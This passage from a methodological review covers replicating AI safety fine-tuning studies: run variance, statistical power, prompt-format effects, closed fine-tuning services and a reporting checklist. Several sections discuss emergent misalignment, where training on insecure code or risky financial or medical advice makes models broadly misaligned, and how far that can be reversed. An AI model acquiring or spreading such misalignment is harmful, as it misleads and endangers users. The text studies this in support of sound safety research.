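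Sahu and Pandey give a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63 for the average, but they calculated it by pooling all 105 results from the five models. A t-interval based on the five runs extends from 0.05 to just above 1, so we know almost nothing about how well the training works on average. It clearly can work, though, because three of the models clicked correctly on at least three-quarters of the screens.

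An average may also be a poor summary because ten runs appeared to fall into two groups, with about 40% near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. However, the test for two peaks was not significant (p = 0.07). Sahu and Pandey calculate that five runs are enough to show that such a repair has some effect. Distinguishing two repairs whose success rates differ by 18 percentage points would take about 46 runs of each.

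Replication also overturned a second claim. In a single run at each training set size, the success rate on another task had risen from 0.47 with 4 examples to 0.82 with 16. With three draws of the data at each size, the average success rates were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40.

The seed explained little of this variation. Sahu and Pandey crossed three fresh batches of training data with eight seeds on each of three tasks, and the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. On the hardest task, the choice of batch accounted for 48%. Much of the rest was unexplained variation between runs, and one configuration scored 0.05 the first time and 0.86 when they retrained it. Chang and colleagues found safety training far more repeatable when they reran it, so a research group needs to measure the variation between runs on its own task.

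Five runs on subsets of one dataset can make a recipe look more reliable than it is. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets from one batch instead of collecting fresh batches, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and the near-total failures disappeared.

Sahu and Pandey's best evidence that the training improves performance on whole tasks is that a trained model completed a networking task in 8 of 20 attempts and the untrained model in 0 of 15 (p = 0.006). But they added attempts after seeing a promising result, partly to reach significance, which makes the p-value too small. A fresh set of attempts, with the number fixed beforehand, would avoid this problem.

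*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a similar discovery on a smaller scale. The researchers had compared recipes using single runs. When they varied the seed, the variation from training was about twice as large as the sampling error that studies usually report.

### New base models and new data

Failure to replicate on a new base model narrows the scope of a result but doesn't refute it. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, but they confirmed the original finding in GPT-4o after training it on insecure code. Instability can also be specific to a model. When Sahu and Pandey trained the same kind of click into a second model, Fara-7B, the average over three seeds was 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and no run failed completely.

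New data can reveal a cause that nobody meant to test. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 questions that each had one risky and one safe answer. The risky advice caused emergent misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. These results could have suggested that a small amount of good data protects a model permanently.

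Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, a second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. Longer answers contain more text to learn from, so the safe phase may have trained the model more than the risky phase did. Repeating the original experiment with more seeds would not have revealed this, because every run would have had the same difference in length.

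They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier researchers believed. Their results best support this conclusion for claims about reversing the misalignment, since the misalignment itself appeared as expected. They used one base model and the usual eight questions, with 50 answers to each, and don't report repeating the training with different seeds. Random variation in training could therefore explain some of the change they attribute to length, although they saw similar trends with medical advice.

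The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, so that a question about donating blood became a request for a function that returns the same wrong answer. They also converted a dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences into code, and the insecure-code dataset into advice. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. Two datasets with the same harmful content can therefore have quite different effects, and a claim about "harmful medical advice" needs support from more than one version of the data.

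### Failed, underpowered or changed

A non-significant replication has not necessarily failed. Suppose a study found that a mitigation lowered the harmfulness rate by 7 points, with a standard error of 2.5 that includes variation between runs. Two other teams then repeat the study.

| Replication | Estimated reduction | Standard error | 95% interval | Compatible with no effect? | Compatible with 7 points? |
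|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 1 point | 1.5 points | −2 to 4 points | Yes | No |
| Team 2 | 3 points | 4 points | −5 to 11 points | Yes | Yes |

Neither reduction is significant. Team 1's result is evidence against the original estimate, and the 6-point difference between them is significant (p = 0.04). Team 2's study was too small to distinguish the original effect from no effect. Because published effects tend to be exaggerated, a replication should be able to detect a smaller effect than the original study reported. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs and prompts.

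A change in procedure can produce a third kind of disagreement, in which both results are correct. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on science questions. It scored 72.4% with one common prompt format and 26.5%, close to guessing, with another, because it didn't follow the second format. A team that changed the format without realising that it mattered would have concluded that the first score was wrong.

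Vaugrante and colleagues encountered all these problems in an early replication project. In June 2024, they tested five prompting techniques on six models current at the time, using 750 reasoning questions they checked by hand. They found few significant improvements. In the original study, adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by about 36% on average, but in their replication the average change was zero.

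They had changed the questions and models to see whether the techniques worked more generally, so the zero is weak evidence that the original result was wrong. As they point out, newer models may already reason step by step without being told to.

Other comparisons in the project had little power. One model's accuracy on a set of 150 questions rose by 8.7 points with the step-by-step instruction, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.14). Another technique, repeating the question, had originally improved the accuracy of two GPT models by an average of 2.7 points. If GPT-3.5 answers about 75% of the questions correctly, the new test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a gain that small. Repeating the question significantly helped both Llama 3 models.

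Vaugrante and colleagues also found a problem without running a new experiment. One original study's headline result was a 115% improvement from adding emotional phrases to prompts, but that figure came from the best of eleven phrases. The average improvement across all eleven was about 4% on the same set of tasks. Checking the published numbers is an easy first step before any replication.

A replication is easiest to interpret if the new team first repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, then changes one thing at a time. Schreiber and Goldstein's work on GPT-4o differed from the original in its team, training and prompts. Because the effect appeared on all six of their benchmarks, the result supports the original finding well. If it had not appeared, any of those changes could have been the reason.

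### What to report and release

Biderman and colleagues recommend releasing the exact evaluation code, because written descriptions omit details that can change a score. They consider publishing the prompts necessary but not sufficient. Their own evaluation software can save each answer and its score, so that others can reanalyse the results without running the model again. Fraser and colleagues ask for all training and generation settings, and Vaugrante and colleagues add the model version and the dates of the experiment.

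Released checkpoints let readers resample answers and try new prompts, and per-prompt labels let them run their own paired or clustered tests. Chang and colleagues released both for their safety-trained models. Checkpoints are especially useful when retraining doesn't reproduce a model's behaviour, as happened when they repeated a pretraining run with the same seed. Releasing every run is practical for studies that train adapters, because the files are small.

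Studies should also state exactly how many training runs the researchers started, how many failed or were left out, and how many prompts and answers remained at each step. A total of 2,200 answers could come from five runs that each answered 440 prompts once, or from one run that answered each of those prompts five times.

Vaugrante and colleagues want researchers to standardise their benchmarks so that results are comparable, but Biderman and colleagues warn that developers may optimise for a popular benchmark, and describe some who fine-tuned models to match a public leaderboard's answer format. A replication can use the original prompts to check the original result and new prompts to see how far it extends.

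The resources needed for repeated runs are a more serious obstacle. Fraser and colleagues consider repeated runs necessary for any claim that one model or mitigation is safer than another, but acknowledge the computing demands and environmental impact. They also recommend testing every generation setting available to users, which multiplies the number of answers needed. Sahu and Pandey's approach uses fewer resources because it sets the number of runs according to the size of the claim and the measured variation. However, their test websites and training system are proprietary, so outsiders can't fully repeat their experiments.

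### Closed fine-tuning services

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service may add safety measures that researchers can't see. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the same datasets that had made the open models more harmful, but its harmfulness rate fell below that of the original model. According to the training log, OpenAI had tested the fine-tuned model against its usage policies before enabling it. A result from such a service therefore reflects the provider's safeguards as well as the training data.

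According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* documentation page, the company checks all fine-tuned models. Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure service, rejects jobs with too much harmful content, and tests each fine-tuned model before customers can deploy it. If a provider blocks the most harmful models, a study can test only the safer ones, which makes the fine-tuning recipe look safer than it is. Researchers should report every rejected job and blocked model.

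These checks can also change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a model failed the company's check even though an earlier one with the same data, seed and settings had passed. A reply mentioned an update to prevent the problem. This is one person's account, but outsiders cannot investigate such a difference.

Researchers may also be unable to test every checkpoint or prompt. Fraser and colleagues could test only the last three of five epochs. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because of ten benchmark questions about political beliefs, so they finished one experiment with 430 questions instead of 440. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't test early stopping on GPT-4o because they had no access to its checkpoints.

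Some replications will soon be impossible. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread, quotes a notice that gives January 6, 2027 as the last day existing customers can start new fine-tuning jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). After that, outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat the GPT-4o experiment that first showed emergent misalignment or collect new answers from its models, though they will still be able to rescore saved answers.

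Fraser and colleagues recommend open models for systematic comparisons, but note that relying on them becomes a problem if closed models behave very differently. Researchers studying a closed model can at least store all its answers and repeat their main comparison on an open one.

### A reporting checklist

The last column describes an invented study of whether adding refusals to a training set makes the resulting model safer.

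| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Recipes, base models and requests it covers | Replacing 500 of 10,000 Dolly examples with refusals lowers Llama-3.2-1B's compliance with harmful requests |
| Plan | Date, main outcome, number of comparisons | Written before training; overall harmfulness rate; one comparison |
| Training data | Examples and amount of text per condition; how the researchers drew them | 10,000 examples per run, drawn afresh each time; 2 million tokens in each condition, within 2% |
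| Training settings | Method, learning rate, batch size, steps, checkpoint tested | Rank-32 adapter; 0.00002; 64; 468 steps; final checkpoint |
| Training runs | Number started, failed and kept; what varied | 11 started, 1 crashed, 5 kept per condition; new seed and data for every run |
| Prompts | Number, source, related groups, selection | 440 requests with no shared templates, fixed in advance |
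| Answers | Number per prompt and model, temperature, length limit, exclusions | 1 each at temperature 0.7, up to 512 tokens; 4,400 in total, none excluded |
| Judge | Version, instructions, cut-offs, errors in each condition | Version and instructions in the release; on 100 blind human labels per condition, the judge's rate was 2 points too high for the control and 1 for the mitigation |
| Result of each run | Exact counts | Control: 207, 224, 194, 216 and 202 of 440; mitigation: 180, 194, 167, 189 and 185 |
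| Estimate | Difference, interval, test and unit of replication | 47.4% to 41.6%, a drop of 5.8 points (95% interval 1.5 to 10.1); t-test on run averages, with ω²/N added for the choice of prompts (ω² = 0.04) |
| Provider's checks | Screening, rejected jobs, blocked models, dates of access | None; the researchers used their own computers |
| Release | Checkpoints, answers, labels, code; reasons for withholding any | 10 adapters, 4,400 labels and all code; harmful answers on request |
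| Limits | What the study did not vary | One base model and one source of data; the interval leaves out judge error |
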